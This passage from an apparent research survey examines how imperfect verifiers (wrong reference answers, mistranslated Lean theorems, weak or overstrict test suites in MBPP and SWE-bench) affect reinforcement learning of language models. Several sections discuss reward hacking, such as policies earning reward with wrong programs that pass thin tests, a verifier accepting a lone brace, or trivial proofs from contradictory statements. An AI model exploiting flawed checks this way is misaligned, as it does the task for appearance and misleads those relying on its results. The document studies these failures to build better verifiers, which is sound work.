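The strict verifier always has the higher precision, but it preserves more of the signal only on the hardest problems. The formula shows that, for two verifiers with equal J, false positives reduce the signal more than false negatives do on problems that the policy solves less than half the time, and less on problems it solves more often.

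This may explain the result of Rad and colleagues. In code generation, with J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. If those scores reflect how often the policy solved its training problems, its success rate on most of them was in the range where false positives do more harm. False negatives might do more harm to a policy that already solves most of its problems.

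The current version of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* withdraws the general advice and states that its runs do not show that either precision or recall should be preferred. Its comparison of two language-model judges cannot answer this question because each judge graded programs from a different policy.

The paper's other evidence was a grid of 25 combinations of injected error rates, but its design could not distinguish the two kinds of error. For each group of responses, one random decision determined whether all passed tests became failures, and another determined whether all failed tests became passes. If only one of these changes happened, every response received the same reward and the advantages were zero. If both happened, the advantages changed sign. Swapping the two error rates does not change the probabilities of these outcomes, at least in groups where no response receives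 a separate penalty for bad formatting.

Runs with the two error rates swapped should therefore differ almost entirely by chance. Their best scores differed by up to 2.6 points (0.886 against 0.860, when the rates were 15% and 50%). That difference is as large as many of the gains reported for better verifiers after one run per configuration.

The case for precision is stronger when errors are systematic, because a policy can learn to avoid false negatives but also to trigger false positives. Gupta and Joshi therefore consider replacing rules with a model-based judge dangerous only if the policy can trigger the judge's false positives. Precision measured before training is no better than J for determining whether the policy can do so.

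## Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer causes both false negatives and false positives. If the correct answer to a problem is 12 but the reference is 14, the verifier rejects every response of 12 and accepts every response of 14. An incomplete reference causes only false negatives. If a problem has two valid answers and the reference lists one, the verifier rejects the other.

### The effect on both error rates

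Let w be the share of problems with a wrong reference, and suppose the policy solves these problems as often as the rest. The verifier rejects all correct responses to them, and its usual share of correct responses to the others, so

effective FNR = w + (1 − w) · FNR

The string matcher in verl rejects 14% of correct answers. If 5% of the reference answers are also wrong, the effective false negative rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.14, or 18.3%.

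False positives rise only as often as the policy gives the same wrong answer as the reference. If m is the share of wrong responses to the affected problems that match the wrong reference, then

effective FPR = (1 − w) · FPR + w · m

If the false positive rate starts at 1%, an m of 2% raises it to 1.05%, and an m of 40% raises it to nearly 3%. The value of m depends on where the error came from. A misprint usually produces a number that nobody would calculate, so m is close to zero. A common misconception, or an answer copied from a similar model, produces a number that the policy may often reach.

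Gupta and Joshi cite an example of training without stored answers, in which the policy's own most common answer served as the reference. Only 37% of these references were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were right, because most wrong answers did not match the wrong reference. Since at most 8% of rewards were wrong, no more than about 13% of rollouts on the problems with wrong references can have matched them. The 92% is less reassuring than it looks because it comes largely from wrong answers that the verifier rightly rejected, and every answer it accepted on those problems was wrong.

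On a single affected problem, the false negative rate is 100% and J is −m. If five of eight rollouts give the correct answer, 12, two give the wrong reference answer, 14, and one gives another wrong answer, GRPO assigns each 14 an advantage of +1.73 and each 12 an advantage of −0.58. If no rollout answers 14, the problem has no effect on the update. But even if only 5% of rollouts match the wrong reference, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one match, which keeps the problem in training.

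### Why comparison with the reference hides the error

An auditor who checks only whether a response matches the reference cannot find wrong reference answers. Several of the audits in earlier sections, including the one by Huang and colleagues, checked only this. Their false negative rates count only errors in the comparison, so the rates during training are higher if some references are wrong.

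The two models that Xu and colleagues used to examine rejected answers in Big-Math also judged whether answers were equivalent to the reference, but they still identified three questions with wrong references. These three cases can't be used to estimate an error rate because nobody had instructed the models to look for them, but a hypothetical rate shows how much the audit could have missed. If 5% of Big-Math's references were wrong, about 50,000 of the million responses would be to those problems. If 80% of those responses were correct, the rejections would include about 40,000 more correct answers, and about 56% of rejected answers would be correct instead of 38.5%.

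### Rates in mathematics

Hand checks of mathematical training sets are rare. *RREDCoT* (2026), a paper on assigning rewards to parts of a response, describes a manual inspection of problems derived from the open-rs collection. It gives the error rate as "15", presumably per cent, without a sample size. The problems came from other datasets that had supposedly already had some curation.

The reference answers were wrong for almost all the questions that looked fairly trivial but were labeled "Hard" and had no worked solution. The label was probably based on how rarely models had matched the reference answer, so an easy problem with a wrong reference would look hard.

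Choosing hard problems for training can therefore concentrate the errors. Suppose 5% of references are wrong and a filter keeps only problems that a model rarely passes. If it keeps all the problems with wrong references and a fifth of the rest, the share of wrong references rises from 5% to 21%. Xu and colleagues' filter concentrated the checker's false negatives in the same way.

Some error rates for other kinds of reference are similar. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, where people marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. The PRM800K figure is therefore not a rate of wrong final answers.

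Benchmarks have received more scrutiny, because a few wrong reference answers matter a great deal once models answer nearly every question correctly. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions. Leading models still failed some elementary word problems on the revised versions. Label errors in the originals had hidden these failures, because readers could attribute the last few missing points to faulty questions.

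The largest correction concerns FrontierMath, a set of original problems by expert mathematicians that the research institute Epoch AI uses to test models. It is an evaluation set, so its errors affected published scores and not a policy's reward. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

| Part of FrontierMath | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
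|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Earlier estimates were far lower. Epoch AI had put the share of erroneous problems at 7% on release. It later knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, a figure that left out errors not yet found, and used 10% as a cautious assumption. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of these errors were genuine, and a thorough human review followed.

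The 42% probably includes more than wrong reference answers, since Epoch AI's original estimate also covered ambiguous problem statements and faults in the scripts that check answers. Scores rose across the board after the update while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest. The rise is consistent with the old version having rejected correct answers. The size of the correction also shows that expert vetting can miss many errors when a typical problem takes a specialist several hours.

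### Labels that were meant to be wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found faulty reference answers while studying training labels that were meant to be wrong. Shao and colleagues had earlier trained a model on labels that were supposed to be 100% wrong, and its accuracy on MATH500 came within 5% of the same model trained on correct labels. These labels were answers Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to DeepScaleR problems that failed the check against the reference. Zhu and Kang read 20 of them and found that eight were correct.

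They then checked the whole set in four steps. GPT-5 Pro used each problem and its reference to list every valid answer. Math-Verify compared the supposedly wrong label with that list, and GPT-5 judged the labels that Math-Verify had not matched. Finally, the researchers read 100 random cases, added the judge's mistakes to its instructions, and repeated the process until a new sample of 100 contained no mistakes.

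This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769. GPT-5 Pro found incomplete references for 9.0% of the original set, and most of the other removals were for missed equivalences. Like Xu and colleagues' 38.5%, the 16.4% is a share of answers that had already failed a check, so it is not the rate of faulty references in DeepScaleR.

The 16.4% figure may also be too low. If 16.4% of the labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. The final sample puts the judge's error rate at no more than about 3% with 95% confidence, so the first sample may have been unrepresentative by chance.

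A minority of correct labels can explain how a model learned from data that was supposed to be entirely wrong. J is close to 1 on the 16.4% of problems with a correct label and −m on the others, where m is the share of the policy's wrong answers that match the wrong label. The average is positive as long as m is below about 20%. This argument is rough because it assumes that what the policy learns on one problem carries over to others. Gupta and Joshi also describe other explanations for such gains, including earlier exposure to the benchmark questions, and consider the matter unsettled.

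### Annotation errors in database questions

Zhu and Kang studied unintentional human errors in BIRD, a Text2SQL dataset. Each example has a question in English and a reference query in the database language SQL, and a response earns the reward if its query returns the same result as the reference. For 600 training examples, one researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and they repeated this until the check passed. They corrected 372 of the examples, or 62%.

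Other counts for BIRD vary widely. Most of the counts below come from *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026), which cites earlier audits. The 32.3% figure comes from Zhu and Kang's description of their test set.

| Part of BIRD | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| 600 training examples | 62% | examples that Zhu and Kang corrected |
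| Another subset of the training examples | 18.2% | errors detected in an earlier check, probably an underestimate |
| Development set | 52% | annotation errors of any kind |
| Smaller development set | 32.3% | examples corrected by the company Arcwise |
| Smaller development set | 16.1% | examples whose reference query needed correction |

The last row is the closest to a rate of wrong references. It comes from a version of the data that leaves mistakes and ambiguities in the questions and background information uncorrected. A faulty question can affect the reward in much the same way as a wrong reference, because a query that correctly answers the question as written may not match the reference. But the 62% does not measure the share of wrong reference queries.

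### What wrong labels did to training

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH500 when trained only on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels than when trained on clean ones. The average drop in score across the mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. On BIRD, five larger models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the 600 original examples than when trained on corrected versions of them.

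The mathematical experiment is close to a worst case for false positives. Every wrong label was an answer the same model had already given, so the policy often matched it, and the policy's average reward was 149% higher than on clean data. The policy would match human typos and mistakes less often. At 10% wrong labels, the level closest to the error rate found in the hand check of open-rs, the loss is small enough that variation between runs could explain much of it. The BIRD result is better evidence about real errors, although some of the gain may come from clearer questions rather than better reference queries.

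Correcting the reward did not help. With half of the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang tested Cai and colleagues' forward correction, supplied with the true noise rates, and four other modifications of GRPO. None gained more than two points over ordinary GRPO on all benchmarks, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean labels. On BIRD, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected examples.

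If the average false negative rate is 50%, the forward correction gives accepted responses a coefficient of 0.5 and rejected ones −0.5. On the problem with the reference of 14, the wrong answer therefore still gets 0.5 and the correct answer −0.5. Any correction that applies the same formula to every problem will preserve this order, because J is negative on the affected problem and positive on the rest. Reversing the order requires knowing which references are wrong. Gupta and Joshi conclude that re-verifying the labels was the only remedy that worked.

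### Formal statements of the wrong theorem

Proof problems can have the equivalent of a wrong reference answer. In Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, a small trusted program called the kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, which then serves as the reference answer. If the translation is wrong, the kernel still works correctly but checks proofs of a different theorem from the one intended.

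*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five Lean benchmarks in 13 versions, about 10,000 problems in all, using programs that looked for known traps. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and any number divided by zero as 0, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something else in Lean. The programs flagged a possible trap when they could not prove it harmless. Of the 4,833 findings, 398 had a mechanical proof of the defect.

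Neither number is an error rate, because the audit counted different versions of the same benchmark separately and one statement can produce several findings. Half of the proven defects are 199 findings in ProverBench about axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, so a prover could cite them instead of proving anything. In FormalMath, the largest benchmark, at most 141 of 5,560 statements (2.5%) have a proven defect. The programs cannot detect a well-formed statement of the wrong theorem, so the share of unfaithful translations could be much higher.

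One ProverBench problem, about whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, contains two mistakes. It defines u as y − 2x, which turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, whose solutions have the form u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The English text swaps u and x in this formula. The Lean version repeats the swap and also omits the definition of u, so it claims that the formula holds for every u and n. Setting y to 1 and the other variables to 0 satisfies the original equation but turns the formula into 0 = 1, so no prover can earn a reward on this problem.

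Other translations make the problem too easy. An early version of a CombiBench problem required N to be the smallest period of a sequence, but it was trivial to prove in Lean that a smaller one existed, presumably because zero counted as a period. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them. Such a statement is more dangerous in training than a wrong number, because the policy can earn the reward with any proof instead of having to produce one particular wrong answer, and the flaw usually makes a proof easier to find. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a case outside benchmarks in which Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, solved a weaker form of Erdős Problem 124 than Erdős had intended. The mistranslation went unnoticed until the system found a trivial proof.

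Impossible and weakened statements shift scores in opposite directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 statements that were impossible to prove. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved three of them and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, where neither had solved any of the originals. Pass rates were lower on a version of ProofNet in which people had repaired weakened statements than on the original. These are evaluation results, and the paper contains no training experiment.

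Even the auditors' examples show how hard it is to judge a translation. They criticise the Lean version of a ProofNet linear algebra exercise for omitting the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. The translation does differ from the original, but the theorem is also true without the condition, since every subspace of a vector space has a complement.

Using a model for the translation adds another source of error. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into Lean before proving them, with 84.5% precision, so about one in six accepted answers is wrong despite a valid proof. Epoch AI used AI to formalise 18 of the 68 statements in a benchmark of open Erdős problems, and warns that those 18 may contain errors although they passed an initial review.

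### Finding the wrong references

The method that takes the least effort is to have several strong models solve each problem without seeing the reference, then check the problems where their answers match each other but not the reference. This finds misprints easily, but it fails on problems that are too hard for the models to agree on. It also misses problems where the models make the same mistake as the reference, and these cause the most false positives if the policy tends to make the same mistakes. Agreement among attempts by a single model is even weaker evidence. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model's most common answer was wrong on 25.85% of MATH500 and 73.33% of AIME 2024, so replacing references with such answers would do far more harm than good.

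Existing training records can also help identify wrong references. A problem that looks easy but the policy never passes may have a wrong reference, as in the open-rs set. It may also have an answer that the checker cannot parse, so someone still has to look at it. This check misses problems where the policy's answer matches a wrong reference, because they look solved.

A strong model can also solve the problem again with the reference in view, as GPT-5 Pro did for Zhu and Kang. This suits incomplete references, since the model can add the missing answers, but a model that has seen a wrong reference may tend to justify it. Mistakes are also more harmful in a training set, where listing a false answer as valid would make the verifier accept it. Zhu and Kang wanted a set of wrong labels, so the same mistake would at worst have lost them a usable example.

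Models raise too many false alarms to be used alone to check formal statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 about six kinds of error in each of 92 problems. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were right. These figures and its accuracy of 54.6% imply that it raised an alarm in about half of the cases where nothing was wrong. Someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to check the alarms.

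Human review can settle cases that models leave open, but it is slow and also misses some errors. In the BIRD corrections, the second researcher saw the proposed correction before judging it, which makes agreement more likely than if the two had worked separately. They had only two conflicts over the 600 examples, so either most errors were obvious or the second researcher tended to accept the proposal. Reviewers who work from a list of flagged problems will also miss any errors that were not flagged. A random sample of unflagged problems, solved by people who have not seen the reference answers, would give an estimate of how many errors remain.

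## Test suites for code

In programming, a response earns the reward only if its code passes every test in the suite. Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a whole number is prime, and the tests check that it answers yes for 2 and 7 and no for 4. A program that answers yes for 2 and every odd number is wrong about 9, but it passes because the suite has too few tests. Now suppose another test requires an error message for −3, but the task never said how to handle negative numbers. A correct program that answers no for −3 will fail.

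Adding tests can only lower the false positive rate and raise the false negative rate, since a program has to pass all of them. The second opinion in a hybrid verifier has the opposite effect. Even rare faults in single tests add up. If each of n tests wrongly rejects a correct program with probability e, independently of the others, then

FNR = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each test independently has a 0.1% chance of rejecting a correct program, a suite of three tests rejects 0.3% of correct programs and a suite of 105 tests rejects 10%. Faults in real suites tend to cluster on a few tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide.

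### Eighty times more tests for HumanEval

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates extra test inputs, partly with a language model and partly by altering existing inputs. It was first used to extend HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extended version has 80 times as many tests and lowered pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, by up to 19.3–28.9%.

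These are the largest drops, not typical ones. They also depend on the precision of the original tests, so they are not a false positive rate. The number of tests is also a weak indicator of a suite's quality. A reduced version of the extended suite, 47 times smaller, caught wrong programs about as well.

### Training with the original and the extended tests

The EvalPlus project later extended MBPP, the collection of basic Python problems, in the same way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used both versions to measure how weak tests affect training. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems. One set of runs based the reward on the original tests, about three per problem, and the other replaced them with the extended tests, about 105 per problem. The runs otherwise matched, with the same five random seeds and 400 steps each. Zhang then tested the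 trained models on 292 other problems from MBPP and HumanEval, always with the extended tests.

Zhang preregistered the design of the comparison and the criterion for its main result. The original tests would count as harmless if the 95% upper bound on the loss in held-out accuracy was below 1.5 points and the share of false positives did not grow during training. Both conditions held. The original tests produced 8.37 points more training reward, and the policies trained on them scored 0.20 points lower on the held-out problems, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the loss.

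The bound is large compared with the improvement from training. Training raised held-out scores by only about two points in each set of runs, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain, and the 1.5 points that the criterion allowed would be most of it. Longer training or a larger model would produce a larger gain, so there would be more to lose.

Most of the extra reward comes from the grading. From Zhang's figures, the average reward was 58.8% with the original tests and 50.4% with the extended ones. In the runs with the original tests, 8.8% of all rollouts passed those tests but failed the extended ones. Regrading the same programs with the extended tests would therefore have produced roughly the whole gap, as expected if the two sets of policies wrote similar programs.

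### What the 15.30% counts

Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the model before training. Of those that passed the original tests, 15.30% failed the extended ones. This figure is one minus precision, with correctness determined by the extended tests, because the denominator is the accepted programs. Gupta and Joshi describe it in a way that a reader could mistake for a false positive rate.

The extended tests are also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 rollouts that the original tests had rewarded but that failed the extended ones, and confirmed only 47.57% as wrong. The others failed mostly because an extended test was faulty, used an input that the task did not allow, assumed a particular convention or ran into a time limit. The confirmed share was 68.84% under the first set of audit rules and fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests. In repeats with two other models, the share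 was 45.37% for deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and 62.78% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, although Zhang audited the Llama repeat less thoroughly.

On the average affected problem, 81% of the disputed programs were wrong. The overall share is much lower because a few problems with faulty extended tests produced many disputes.

If the programs that Zhang did not confirm as wrong were all correct, these counts imply that, on the rollouts, the original tests accepted roughly 9% of wrong programs and the extended tests rejected roughly 8% of correct ones. The original tests seem to have rejected very few correct programs, so their J is about 0.9. The extended tests' J cannot be much higher, even if they accepted no wrong programs. The experiment therefore compared two imperfect suites of similar quality, one with mostly false positives and the other with mostly false negatives. The theory of random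 errors would predict a held-out difference near zero in this case. Such a result does not show how a policy trained on flawless tests would have done.

### Why the wrong programs did not spread

The policy did not learn to write more of the wrong programs that pass, even though the systematic errors in these tests made that possible. The share of rewarded rollouts that failed the extended tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change within the noise.

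One reason is that the base models already made the same mistakes, and training rewarded those mistakes without producing new ones. Zhang sampled new programs from the three base models on 11 problems with persistent errors. On nine of the problems, the base models' accepted wrong programs gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as those from trained policies. Pooling the models differently reduces the nine to seven.

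The mistakes also had little in common for the policy to learn. On the problem with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and a search of the disputed programs found no sign of deliberate tricks. Writing a program that mishandles one problem's unusual inputs earns the policy no extra reward on the next problem, whereas Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone brace on many problems, so learning to write one increased reward across all of them.

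In GRPO, a wrong program that passes the tests gets the same advantage as a correct one in the same group. GRPO specifically favours wrong programs only when every accepted program in the group is wrong. This happened in 11.9% of groups with at least one acceptance, if the extended tests are right. Training on those groups could have entrenched errors on problems with the weakest test suites, but there were few chances for this because each of the 250 problems came up only about three times in a run, given that the published counts imply 16 rollouts, or two problems, per step.

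Zhang repeated the experiment with 800 steps and the two other models, and the share of such groups still did not grow. This is fairly strong evidence against growth for the DeepSeek model, but the Llama runs varied so much that a rise of four points would probably not have been detectable. If the batch size stayed the same, the policy saw each problem only about six times in 800 steps. A policy that sees the same problems dozens of times might still settle on whichever wrong program passes the tests.

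### Repairing the 18 worst suites

The sampling before training predicted well which problems would have errors. Zhang ranked the problems by the share of accepted programs that failed the extended tests, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the same share during training. On the 77 problems that the sampling had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The sampling missed 74 problems, but their errors were rarer and added little to the total.

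The errors are so concentrated that repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of them. Gupta and Joshi report this as the effect of a repair, but the figure is calculated from the counts, and Zhang did not train a policy on the repaired suites. Some of the 18 rank among the worst because their extended tests reject correct programs. Adding those tests to the original suite would make it worse, so someone has to find out whether the original or the extended suite is wrong before changing either.

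Better tests may help more in competitive programming. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) cites two projects, CodeContests+ and HardTestGen, in which tests with fewer errors improved reinforcement learning. Competition programs must be fast as well as correct, so a suite with only small inputs can accept slow solutions. Training on such a suite could teach the policy to write slow programs, whereas the mistakes in MBPP are scattered and don't reward any one habit. False negatives should matter less, because a competition problem specifies exactly which outputs are correct.

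### Wrong patches that pass repository tests

Repository tasks leave much more unspecified. In SWE-bench, the best-known collection, a model must resolve a reported issue in an open-source project by writing a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. The tests come from the developers' own fix, the reference patch. The model's patch must pass the tests for the issue without breaking tests that passed before. People who build such collections usually check only that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, which does not show whether the tests accept other correct patches or reject incorrect ones.

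*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The developers changed a function called `escape`, and another function, `urlize`, needed a matching change. The tests check only what `escape` returns, so a patch that gets `escape` right but leaves `urlize` broken passes.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many tasks accept at least one patch that behaves differently from the reference. Gupta and Joshi cite an early version of this work, which reported rates of 28.5% for sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an engineer-screened subset, and at least 25.0% for R2E-Gym, a training collection. The revised version reports 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) for SWE-bench Verified, because it excludes three tasks whose only passing patches were equivalent to the reference fix. For R2E-Gym, it reports 2 to 4 of 16. Using a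 stronger model to search for such patches raised the SWE-bench Verified rate to 57.8%. These rates depend on the search as well as the tests, so a low rate may only reflect a weak search.

It is also a poor measure of how often a policy is rewarded for a wrong patch, since one bad patch is enough to count the task. Shares of accepted programs are closer to what matters in training. The 7.8% in the next table comes from *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), which cites an earlier study of three systems. The MBPP row is calculated from the rollout counts above. The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym rows cover patches that other researchers selected as training examples because they passed.

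| Tests | Accepted programs examined | Share found wrong | What counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, original tests | about 18,800 rollouts | 7.1% | failed the extended tests and confirmed in Zhang's audit |
| SWE-smith | 873 patches | 6.9% | differed from the reference on a case in the issue, and a model judged the fix wrong |
| R2E-Gym | 485 patches | 5.4% | the same |
| SWE-bench Verified | patches from three systems | 7.8% | incorrect according to the earlier study |
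| SWE-Gym | 1,854 distinct patches | 26.1% | two models judged the patch wrong, and a run exposed broken behaviour |

The first four figures are close even though the researchers obtained them in very different ways. No person checked the labels for SWE-smith and R2E-Gym. A second model labeled most of the same SWE-smith patches wrong, plus 32 others, which would raise the share of wrong patches to 10.5%.

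SWE-Gym, another training collection, stands out. Its patches came from an untrained model with nine billion parameters. A weaker model submits more wrong patches for each correct one, which lowers precision even if the tests are equally good. Zhang and colleagues also removed duplicates, which may have eliminated more correct patches than wrong ones. But their rule misses incomplete fixes that break nothing else, and they left another 37.3% of the patches undecided.

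### Tests written by models

Language models can write the missing tests, but these tests often reject correct code. Rajan found that 61.9% of model-written repair tests failed on the reference patch. If any one of those failing tests were added to a suite unchecked, the suite would reject the developers' own fix and probably most other correct patches.

Running each new test on the reference patch removes these failures with little effort. The remaining tests may still not block the wrong patches they were written for. A language model judged whether each test would, and 16 of the 42 approvals that Rajan could check by running the code were wrong. Gupta and Joshi, again citing the early version, report that such a procedure repaired 9 of 11 tasks. In the revised version, the model declared seven of the faulty tasks repaired, and running the tests confirmed one of those repairs.

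Passing on the reference patch also doesn't show that a test accepts other correct patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for checking this, with 619 tasks and 82,579 patches written by coding agents. According to Rajan, only 9.21% of the model-written suites tested accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one. This standard is demanding because a single mistake fails a suite, but a suite that supplies rewards for thousands of rollouts will also be run on many different patches.

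### Tests that demand unstated details

False negatives are at least as common in repository tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least 59.4% of those audited had tests that reject correct solutions. At least six engineers reviewed each audited problem. When OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, three experts had checked every problem to remove this kind of fault.

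The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them reliably in 64 runs. A test that rejects correct solutions can make a model fail, so this selection favors problems with such tests. Across the whole benchmark, the share is at least 82 of 500, or 16.4%, which assumes that none of the other 362 problems has such a test.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* examined the 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading, so the 30% is not purely a false-negative rate. A commenter in the discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which put the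 share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

The most detailed breakdown comes from the benchmark's maintainers. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and assigned each to one main defect:

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something that the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
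| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Grading software or its environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The first two rows cover 156 tasks, or 21% of the original set, which is within the commenter's range. Counting all 480 tasks as errors would be misleading, because nearly half of them needed only changes to the grading files, such as running fewer unrelated tests.

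In one of the 119 repaired tasks, the instructions said to use the name of an application's folder if no other name was available. Two agents therefore reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample" because the reference patch removes the ".app" ending, a step the instructions had not mentioned. Adding one sentence to the instructions fixed the task. Tasks with missing tests were harder to repair. Dan and colleagues' engineers added only one check, so 33 of the 34 tasks in the third row were removed.

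### Training on audited repository tasks

Gupta and Joshi knew of audits of repository tasks but no training experiments when they completed their survey. Zhang and colleagues have since audited SWE-Gym and trained on the result. They had two language models compare each check in the tests with the issue, and counted a suspected false negative only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that at least one model considered reasonable. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. Two of the researchers read 45 of the suspected checks without knowing the verdicts and agreed in 33 cases that the test required something that neither the issue nor the code specified, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

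These faulty tasks were most common among those that looked hardest. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that the untrained model failed in all eight attempts were faulty, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Engineers often drop tasks that a model never solves. That filter would have removed 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the groups in which those tasks affected the update, because a model trained with GRPO learns little from tasks it never solves.

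The faulty tasks that remain can teach the policy the wrong thing. One issue in pandas, a data analysis library, asks for a warning that a feature will be removed. It doesn't specify the wording, but the test requires the developers' exact text. In one group of eight rollouts, every patch added a warning. Two passed because they matched the developers' wording, and four failed only because they didn't. GRPO made the developers' wording more likely, even though those four patches had also done what the issue asked.

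Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each set, and tested the policies on tasks from other repositories:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

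Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks, at the same average difficulty. With three runs per set, the standard error of each difference is about 1.4 points, so neither gain is conclusive by itself. But when gains are averaged over the two benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than any run on original tasks. The audited set contains only 42 repaired tasks and differs from the original set mainly because faulty tasks were replaced with other tasks, so some of the gain could come from the new tasks being more useful in other ways.

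Adding tests to catch wrong patches made no detectable difference to benchmark scores. The new tests covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives. Training reward on those 143 tasks fell by 13 points, but regrading patches from the earlier runs with the new tests lowered their reward by about as much. As in the MBPP experiment, the stricter tests changed the measurement far more than the policy. The benchmarks could also have missed an improvement, because their own tests accept some wrong patches and a policy wouldn't score higher for writing fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues cite another project, Arctic-SWE, which found a gain from stronger tests on 4,889 tasks whose tests were known to be too weak, but it ran each configuration only once.
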